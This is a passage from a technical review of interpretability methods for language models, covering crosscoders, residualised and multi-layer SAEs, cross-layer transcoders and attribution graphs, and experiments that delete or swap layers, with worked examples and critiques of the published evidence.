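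Individual features still suggest a link between coherence and abstraction. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for negative emotions and judgements, active on words like "regret" and "gruesome", had 7.0. Features for digits and for short word fragments had 1.0. These examples come from the two ends of the scale, so they don't establish how strong the link is overall.

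GPT-4o-mini also sorted the features into semantic and surface-level ones. Out of 16,384 features per model, it classed between 128 and 405 as semantic in the standard crosscoders, and between 1,195 and 3,319 in those with both factorisation and masking. The comparison leaves out the factorised version without masking, so it doesn't show which of the two changes caused the increase. Every main result also comes from a single training run.

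If the link holds up, it needn't mean that several layers jointly form abstract concepts. A digit may be easiest to detect in the earliest of the eight states, before information about the token fades, while an abstract concept may be present but noisy in all of them. Combining the states would then make the concept easier to detect but help little with the digit.

### One feature at different layers

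A crosscoder has one activation per token for all layers, so it can't represent a feature appearing at different depths on different tokens. Suppose a concept is present only at layer 5 for half of the relevant tokens and only at layer 9 for the other half. The crosscoder would give the feature about half its full weight at each layer, and the feature would appear to span two layers when it is present at only one on any given token.

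Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the states from every layer but encoded each state separately. All layers therefore share one dictionary, but a feature's activation can differ from layer to layer. The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the running state preserves information.

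Individual features were often active at just one layer for a given token, but that layer could differ between tokens. The variance of a feature's activation over layers was about a hundred times larger across many tokens than on a single token. These results suggest that the depth of a stage can depend on the text, whereas a refinement chain gives each stage a fixed layer.

The multi-layer SAE has the opposite bias to the crosscoder. It requires a feature to keep the same direction across layers, so a feature that drifts may seem to vanish after one layer and be replaced by another entry. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by converting the states with tuned lenses, which adjust for differences between layers, and got qualitatively similar results. A general correction may still miss drift that is specific to one feature. In larger models, features were active at more layers,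 which is consistent with the greater similarity between neighbouring layers' states in those models.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, assign each word's state at a lower layer to one of 400 vectors instead of using graded activations. A small transformer then uses these vectors to reconstruct the states at a higher layer. The transformer also receives the original lower-layer states, so the 400 vectors don't have to contain all the information needed for the reconstruction. In RoBERTa, an older 12-layer model, the word "entertainment" was assigned to one vector in a negative film review and to another in a positive one, so the vectors can represent more than the word itself.

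To test the vectors, Garg and colleagues removed the direction of the most important word's vector from a representation of the whole text and measured how well a classifier still worked. Their method caused the largest drop in performance in 5 of 12 settings, more than any alternative. The largest drop overall was 93.2%, for film reviews in RoBERTa, but a version trained on only one layer reached 92.8%.

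In that case, the classifier's accuracy on a two-class task fell to about 6%. Losing the information should have left it near the 50% expected from guessing, so the removal must have pushed most reviews towards the wrong class. The method also links only two layers, such as 8 and 12, and provides no evidence about where between them a concept appears.

### Training on what earlier layers don't predict

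Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate SAE for each layer but remove predictable information before training it. Their residualised SAEs work as follows:

1. Choose a few layers. For Pythia-1.4B, these were layers 0, 6, 12 and 18.
2. For each pair of successive chosen layers, fit a linear map that predicts the later state from the earlier one at the same position: h(later) ≈ A h(earlier) + k.
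3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, r = h(later) − A h(earlier) − k.
4. Rescale the residuals and train the later layer's SAE on them. The first chosen layer gets an ordinary SAE.
5. To reconstruct a later state, apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier state and add the decoded residual.

Suppose the state at layer 6 contains 3d, and by layer 12 the model has added 2p independently of d. If the map learns to carry d forward unchanged, the residual contains only 2p, so the SAE at layer 12 doesn't have to learn d again.

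The method removes more than copies. If the model always adds 0.5p for each unit of d, the map can predict that addition too, and the method removes it from the residual along with the copy. A residualised SAE may therefore miss some gradual refinement. The residual still contains what the layers compute nonlinearly and what attention brings in from other positions, and the method doesn't separate the two.

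Even a nonlinear result can change its appearance. Take a new feature that is on only when two earlier features, p and q, are both on, each having the value 0 or 1. If p and q are each on half the time and independent, the best linear prediction is

0.5p + 0.5q − 0.25

The residual is then +0.25 when p and q agree and −0.25 when they differ. An SAE trained on it would learn a feature for "both or neither" instead of "both". When each feature is on 5% of the time, this hardly matters, because the map predicts only about a tenth of the new feature's variance.

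### Less variance, better predictions

On Pythia-1.4B, the residualised SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in the original states, depending on how many features could be active, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. The residualised SAEs' decoder directions overlapped less, as expected if their dictionaries contain fewer duplicates.

Poduval and colleagues then replaced the model's states at all four layers with SAE reconstructions and measured the error in its next-token predictions. When every SAE received the original states as input, the residualised SAEs did better than the ordinary ones at every level of sparsity. With 320 active features per layer, their error was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In a harder test, where each SAE received states already altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features could be active, but residualised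 SAEs did better with 160 or 320.

The advantage was clearer in Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, where the researchers chose layers spaced four, six or eight apart. In the harder test, replacing the states increased the prediction error by 0.74–1.09 with residualised SAEs, which is still a serious loss of performance, and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones.

Explained variance and prediction error can diverge because a component may vary widely and still have little effect on the output. Poduval and colleagues infer that residualised SAEs devote more of their capacity to what the model uses next. That is plausible, but the reconstruction procedure offers a simpler partial explanation. A residualised reconstruction of layer 18 uses the active features from layers 0, 6 and 12 as well as its own, whereas an ordinary SAE uses only those from layer 18. The total number of active features is the same,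 but residualised SAEs use more of them to reconstruct the later layers.

They also compared the damage from replacing all the layers with the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone:

interaction = (increase in error with all layers replaced) − (sum of the separate increases)

For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, this was strongly negative, especially with few active features. Duplicates may partly explain this. If four dictionaries all omit the same carried information, the sum includes that loss four times, while the joint replacement causes it only about once. For the residualised SAEs, the value was much closer to zero when at least 80 features could be active.

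They were also better in most tests of whether a few features could identify a concept. On Gemma, the best single feature averaged 84.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for ordinary SAEs. But on Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier while keeping the information it needed.

Residualised SAEs resemble crosscoders, though they are built differently. A feature with direction d at layer 6 appears in the reconstruction of layer 12 with direction A d, and the next map carries it on to layer 18. It therefore acts like a feature in a weakly causal crosscoder, which starts at one layer and continues through later ones with a changing direction. However, a residualised SAE uses one matrix to change the directions of all features between two layers, while a crosscoder learns each feature's later directions separately.

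Another design, from *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting from the output and working backwards. This favours features that help to predict the output and leaves out information that is present in a layer but doesn't help with that prediction.

### Joint formation or later amplification

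With all these dictionaries, a feature can gain strength over several layers in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers may form a feature jointly. Every layer adds to the same running state, so two layers can work almost in parallel, both using earlier results that reach them directly. This is most likely when the model has more layers than the computation has steps. They also note that one layer could form the feature on its own and the next amplify it. Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish a feature that persists across layers from one that several layers form together.

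An invented example shows why a crosscoder can't distinguish joint formation from amplification. In the joint case, the MLPs of layers 5 to 8 each compute one unit of the feature from the same earlier inputs. In the amplified case, layer 5 computes one unit, and each later MLP adds another only if it detects the feature in its input.

| How the feature forms | Strength after layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Strength after layer 8 without layer 5's contribution |
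|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 writes it and later layers copy it | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Layers 5 to 8 form it jointly | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Layer 5 forms it and later layers amplify it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |

The decoder weights can rule out simple copying here, since copying gives a constant strength. But they are identical for joint formation and amplification, and the feature can have the same direction and be active on the same texts in both cases. Joint formation is close to what the first section called direct reuse, and amplification is a form of gradual amendment. Stepwise building can produce a similar profile if the crosscoder merges a concept with the word from which the model computed it, as in the inflation example.

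A feature that spans layers 5 to 8 therefore shows which layers' states contain something that correlates with the concept, and it replaces four matched SAE features with one. It doesn't show which layer formed the concept or whether the later layers needed the earlier version. The crosscoder for a single MLP could help narrow this down. Amplification is more likely if the MLP in layer 6 mainly responds to the feature that layer 5 has written, and joint formation is more likely if it mainly responds to the original inputs. To confirm either account, researchers would still have to ablate layer 5's contribution in the model itself.

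## Tracing which features cause which

Ablating features one at a time is impractical when hundreds are active on a single token and each may affect thousands of others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate all these effects at once for a given prompt and then test the most important ones by intervention. The result is an attribution graph, like the ones that linked "small" to "large", "grand" and their Chinese equivalent in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

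### Replacing the MLPs

SAE features are hard to connect across layers because the MLP between them is nonlinear, so how much one feature affects another depends on everything else in the state. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the MLP. Its encoder turns the MLP's input into a few active features, and its decoder predicts the MLP's output from them. These features can then replace the neurons.

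A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If x(l) is the state at layer l, the feature activations a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

E(l) is the layer's encoder matrix, D(k→l) contains the directions that layer k's features write into layer l's MLP output, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for active features. The design resembles a weakly causal crosscoder, but it reconstructs what the MLPs add to the running state rather than the state itself.

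Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with its largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50% of cases. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the CLT still changed the prediction too often to simply replace the MLPs.

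### From one prompt to a graph

Circuit tracing therefore builds a corrected substitute for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the numbers by which it normalises each state, and the difference between each MLP's output and the CLT's prediction.
2. Replace the MLPs with CLT features, keep attention and normalisation fixed at the recorded values, and add the differences back as "error nodes".
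3. Calculate the effect of each active feature on later features and on the possible next tokens.
4. Prune the graph to the features and connections that matter most for the output.
5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the groups by intervening in the original model.

After step 2, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the CLT missed. The matching output therefore isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

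Fixing attention and normalisation leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear step. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is then

effect(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where w multiplies the directions that s writes by the direction that t detects, over every route through skip connections and the fixed attention heads. The input to t is the sum of all such effects. If a Texas feature receives 4 from Dallas features, 2 from "state" features and 1 from an error node (the numbers are invented), its input is 7, and four-sevenths of it comes from Dallas.

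A connection in the graph is direct if it passes through no other feature. It can run through the skip connections alone or also pass through attention from one position to another.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every effect and rescale each node's inputs so that they sum to 1. With these numbers in a matrix A, influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

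Each higher power covers paths one step longer. If half of t's input comes from s, and t supplies 40% of the answer's input, the path from s through t contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the answer's input. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and connections roughly five-hundredfold, though the graph can still contain hundreds of nodes.

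### What the interventions test

To test a graph, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, often by setting them to the negative of their normal values. They then check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Some of these predictions are almost certain to hold. Suppose the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which promote "Austin". The intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and keeps attention fixed throughout. If the Texas features take their input at that layer, suppressing the Dallas features must lower their activation by the calculated amount. Checking whether the effect continues to "Austin" is a more informative test, because that depends on layers that the model recomputes.

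Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and its substitute. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the two models diverged over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short links than for the long chains needed to show how a concept is built up through the whole network.

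The method also leaves out several kinds of computation. Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. When a story about Aunt Sally breaks off after a later "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which attention selected that token because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

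Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In the graph for a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled text were error nodes, and researchers couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature may matter because something has switched it off. For example, when a model recognises a person's name, features for the name can suppress a "can't answer" feature.

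Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand solves this for one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

### Seven Copenhagen features

The number of steps in a graph depends partly on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's MLP output. This graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced them all. The average path from the input to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

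Such a path means that MLPs at several depths wrote similar information again. The skip connection alone wouldn't produce it, because that connection carries Copenhagen information past the MLPs, and transcoders reconstruct what the MLPs add. One likely reason for the repetition is that the running vector grows and dilutes early contributions, so the model has to amplify information that must stay readable.

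A CLT can predict all of this rewriting from one early feature. This simplification is sensible if the later MLPs only strengthen an existing concept, because a chain of seven near-copies would otherwise look like seven stages of refinement. But it can also hide a real interaction. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model also works this way, the CLT has misrepresented it.

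The same design makes long connections harder to interpret. If a CLT feature at layer 1 affects another at layer 15, the connection includes everything the first feature writes into the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 14. Layer 15 may therefore appear to reuse an early result directly when the MLPs in between have recomputed it. A one-step connection in a CLT graph is poor evidence for a direct path in the model.

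### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have identified the state first and then its capital, or it could have learned to associate the whole phrase with Austin.

The graph contains a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". The shortcut goes from Dallas to the answer without passing through Texas.

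Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the "say a capital" features were suppressed, the model no longer answered with a capital. So the model gets the state and the kind of answer required from separate parts of the prompt and combines them late in the computation.

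The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is some of the best evidence that a model builds an answer in steps, because the swap changed an intermediate concept that doesn't appear in the prompt. The spider and ant swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a similar experiment done with a different tool.

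The swap also shows that the shortcut's effect is limited. Dallas was still in the prompt and still made Austin more likely, but not by enough to preserve the answer. It is harder to say how much the shortcut contributes in a normal run, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this computation.

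The shortcut itself has two possible explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Or a late MLP may respond to Texas, while the CLT assigns part of that response to the Dallas feature that usually comes before it. Either would appear in the graph as a connection that bypasses Texas. (Removing whole layers gives a separate test of multi-step questions.)

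A refinement chain would probably miss the steps from Dallas to Texas and from "small" to "large", because in both cases the second concept is not a more refined version of the first.

### A sum that takes two steps

Simple arithmetic provides a case where a step is unavoidable for any single feature. Suppose a feature receives information about two digits, x and y. Its input is a sum u(x) + v(y), and it is active when that sum exceeds a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

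[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must as well, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. No single feature can therefore detect a sum of 5 directly from the digits without also being active on a wrong pair.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, intermediate features connect the input to the answer. One responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. A parallel route estimates the size of the sum, and the two routes combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

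The argument rules out a single feature computing the last digit of the sum, but a single layer could still do it if it had a separate feature for every pair of digits, each writing the answer directly to the output. Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can favor this kind of lookup table even when the model works in steps.

### A CLT that skips a step

To find out whether CLTs do this, researchers built a toy network whose steps they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and two MLP layers with skip connections. The first layer computes

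e = max(0, a − b − 1) and f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1) and h = max(0, d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The result i depends on these four values and is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four activated on the four input combinations that make i equal to 1, and the other four activated when one of the pairs matched. They wrote the right answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph connects the inputs to e, f, g and h and, separately, to i. It has no connection from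 the intermediate values to i, although cutting that connection in the real network destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders recovered the missing connection.

One reply to this result is that the difference may not matter if the CLT gives the right output every time. It matters once the inputs change. A simple one-step network shows why. It has four neurons, one for each choice of signs in

max(0, ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

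and adds up their outputs. It agrees with the two-step network on all 16 inputs. Now set a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. In the two-step network, e is 2 and i is 1. In the one-step network, every neuron gives 0. Someone who mistook one network for the other would predict the wrong output as soon as an input fell outside the training set. (This one-step network is an illustration, and the trained CLT has different weights.)

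The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. For each feature, the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues adds

tanh(k × |D| × a)

to the training loss, multiplied by a constant. Here a is the feature's activation, k sets the scale, and |D| is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, this one therefore favours spreading a feature over several layers. If each decoder vector has length 1 and k × a is 1, a feature that writes to four layers (|D| = 2) costs tanh(2), or 0.96. Four features that each write to one layer cost 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05.

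That discount is useful when later MLPs only amplify an early concept. But it applies equally when a later layer computes something new, if early features can predict the result.

With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, however, a lookup table for the toy problem would need 1,024 features to recognise every combination in which all pairs differ, while the two-step method would need only 20 intermediate neurons. The bias towards lookup tables should therefore be strongest where there are few combinations to cover, as in the toy network, or where the same text occurs repeatedly.

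### CLTs and per-layer transcoders in real models

The same researchers looked for signs of this bias in real models. They trained both types of transcoder on the smallest GPT-2 in closely matched ways. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders' active features were spread fairly evenly across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' positive contribution to the top answer came from layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth.

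These patterns fit the objection but don't prove it. A CLT that correctly merged seven amplified Copenhagen features into one at layer 1 would also shift activity towards the early layers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the later layers used an intermediate result, but nobody has a list of the true steps in these models.

In the MIT License, a standard text for sharing software, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph has general features for lists of present-tense verbs, along with features that promote forms of "sell". The verb-list features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers found no counterpart to them in the CLT graph, whose main features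 connected mostly to layers 0 and 1, as if the model had memorised the text.

The verb features evidently affect the output, so the CLT graph is incomplete without them. But the two sets of transcoders came from different teams, and the CLT may have missed these features for other reasons, such as the size of its dictionary. The researchers accept that the model may use a lookup table here and that the per-layer transcoders may have added structure that isn't in the model.

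Per-layer transcoders also aren't clearly closer to the model overall than cross-layer transcoders. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its substitutes, the directions of the changes in the substitutes matched those in the model about equally well for both types. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest ones the errors then built up slightly faster.

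One possible remedy is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer in the penalty, as the crosscoder does. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also make training take less compute. Neither has been tested systematically.

Until then, what appears in a CLT graph is more reliable evidence than what is missing. The bias removes intermediate steps, so it can't easily explain why the Texas features appeared, and the swap to California confirmed their role. A missing intermediate step in another graph is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use one.

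### Tracing a probe's score

Attribution graphs usually start from a predicted token and work backwards, so they can miss a concept that the model detects but doesn't express. For instance, a model may detect that a quotation in a harassment report is toxic and correctly predict the harmless word "removed". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* introduces Concept-Targeted Attribution, which starts from a probe's score instead.

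The probe's direction is the difference between the average states of texts with and without the concept, and its score is how far a state lies along that direction. The researchers trained a probe at each layer. They mostly traced the score at the layer where it rose most steeply, because accuracy may peak at a later layer, where the model is only carrying the information forward. The rest of the procedure is ordinary circuit tracing with CLTs.

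For each prompt, they built a probe graph for the probe's score and an output graph for the next token. They then removed features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the output graph, or in both. The table gives the average score over 50 prompts and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed. Scores aren't comparable between the two models.

| Model and concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
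|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only features for toxicity eliminated most of the probe's score but didn't change the next token on any prompt. Removing the output-only features changed the next token on every prompt but had little effect on the score. A model can evidently lose much of its linear representation of toxicity and still predict the same next token.

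The researchers' conclusion that separate circuits represent concepts and produce output is too strong. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score more than removing the probe-only ones, and it changed the next token on 38% of prompts. Truthfulness is even less separable. The probe-only features accounted for less than a third of its score, while removing the shared ones eliminated nearly all of it and changed two-thirds of the predictions.

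Part of the separation may also come from the order of the layers. The toxicity score comes from layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Features in later layers can affect the next token, but they can't change a score already computed. The output graphs seem to include such features, since those for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B contained about 370 features even though the probe was at layer 1. The researchers also didn't compare the results with removing the same number of random features, so it's unclear how surprising it is that the next token changes when they remove some 350 features chosen for their influence on it.

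The truthfulness result in Llama-3.2-1B is weak evidence either way, because the probe was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and there were only about 11 probe-only features to remove. The toxicity probe was 91% accurate, and the basic separation held, but removing the shared features *raised* the probe's score. Those features must have been lowering the score on balance, so a feature can belong to a concept's graph without supporting the concept.

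The toxicity probe seems to depend heavily on vocabulary, and much less on a concept built up over 22 layers. Two first-layer features did most to predict its score in Gemma-2-2B, one active on insults about people's mental capacity and the other on swearing and slurs. Each appeared in roughly half of the prompts. The probe's training data pair toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions on the same topic, which the researchers say isolates the intent to harm, but the pairs still differ in their offensive words.

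This emphasis on the first layer might also come partly from the CLT. In example prompts, starting at roughly layers 8 to 12, the graphs for neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features. The researchers take this as a sign that an early core persists while later layers refine it. But a CLT would give the same impression if later MLPs rebuilt the concept in ways that early features could predict.

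For truthfulness, the most informative features were in the middle layers and were better at marking false statements than true ones. One of the strongest responded to the names of cities and countries. Many of the test statements were about where cities are, so the graph may show how the model handles such statements rather than a general representation of truth.

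## Removing, skipping and swapping layers

Circuit tracing follows particular features through one prompt, and its results depend on the dictionary that supplies those features. Deleting or reordering whole layers is much cruder, but it requires no dictionary and works on any text. It also tests fairly directly whether each layer builds on the one before.

### Deleting one layer or swapping two

Lad and colleagues studied models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main deletion and swapping results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn by setting its output to zero, and swapped each pair of adjacent layers so that layer l + 1 ran before layer l.

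A swap tests something narrower than a deletion. Write f(h) for what the first of two layers adds to a state h, and g(h) for what the second adds. In the normal order, the result is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

and in the swapped order it is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

Suppose two neighbouring layers, each given the input h, would add f(h) and g(h) to it. If neither layer responds much to what the other adds, running them in either order gives roughly h + f(h) + g(h), so swapping them changes little. In the middle of the network, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them, as we would expect if neighbouring layers do useful work but mostly don't use each other's output.

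The 72–95% figure that Lad and colleagues report is how often the modified model's most likely next token matches the unmodified model's. It can hardly include the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised the prediction error. Sensitivity to changes in the first layer is therefore a more general finding than sensitivity to changes in the last layers.

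Lad and colleagues explain the first layer's importance by calling it an extension of the embedding that converts tokens into the form later layers use. They add that its output depends only on the current token, which is too strong, because Kamoda and colleagues found heads in GPT-2's first layer that favour earlier pieces of the same word. But if the first layer does convert the embeddings, removing it would ruin the model's output even on text made up entirely of single-token words, so the damage from removing it is poor evidence that it joins tokens.

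A model that still works without one layer may not work without several. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. When an algorithm chose layers that weren't next to each other, the model kept 94% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When the algorithm could also choose adjacent layers, the model kept 40%. On programming tasks, the figures were 60% and 8%. Removing six to eight evenly spaced or random layers also did a lot of damage, so spacing alone wasn't enough.

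The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues report that when Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, it did almost as well on a broad multiple-choice exam but worse at maths, and that every study of this kind has found maths to be the exception.

### The four proposed stages

From these results and several others, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages.

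| Stage | Proposed role | Deletion and swapping | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Very harmful at the first layer | Early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Mild damage | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Mild damage | Logit-lens predictions narrow; neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
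| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer useful | Harmful at the last layer in some models | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common; MLP outputs grow |

Deleting or swapping layers reveals only a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. These experiments don't show a boundary between the second and third stages. The evidence for that boundary comes from probes, the logit lens and a classification of neurons.

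Some of that evidence is thin. The probe for the second stage predicted whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed between roughly 52% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. For the third stage, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens start to appear around the midpoint, and suppressing neurons outnumber them near the end. This method shows what the neurons could do to the output directly, but not how they affect other layers.

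To test the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues ran each layer twice in blocks of five, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, and repeating those at around 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. Late layers evidently sharpen the prediction. But repetition strengthens the promoting neurons as well as the suppressing ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the model sharpens its prediction by removing obsolete features.

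The researchers say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The scheme describes where certain kinds of work are common, but doesn't establish that each stage builds on the output of the one before.

### Why a model can survive losing a useful layer

If deleting a layer only slightly reduces performance, the layer might have done nothing, another layer might do the same work, or later layers might change their output to compensate.

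In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the last of these in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the top answer, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to that score through the skip connections, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how far the score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let the later layers respond.

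For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should normally be at least as large because the damage can spread. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. These responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

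To take invented numbers, suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the score of "baseball". After its removal, a later attention layer adds 4 more than usual, and the late MLPs subtract 3 less:

total change = −10 + 4 + 3 = −3

Someone who measured only the final score would conclude that the layer was worth 3. McGrath and colleagues say that important components may be the most likely to have such backup. Their model was trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts during training), so dropout can't explain the effect. They conjecture that components sometimes fail during ordinary training, which would reward robustness.

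The experiment measured the score of an answer, so it doesn't show whether later layers also replace the features that the missing layer would have supplied. Removing layers in pairs would help test this. If two layers can each identify Texas from Dallas, deleting just one does no harm and makes that layer look unnecessary, but deleting both does harm. The damage from removing consecutive layers in LLaDA-8B could occur because neighbouring layers back each other up in this way. A simpler possible explanation is that the layer after the gap receives a state too unlike the ones it received in training.

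### Measuring how much layers depend on one another

Csordás and colleagues looked at what a deletion does inside the model. They run a prompt normally and record every state h(l). They then run it again with layer s skipped, which gives altered states h̄(l), and calculate how much the update from each later layer l has changed:

D(s, l) = |[h(l+1) − h(l)] − [h̄(l+1) − h̄(l)]| / |h(l+1) − h(l)|

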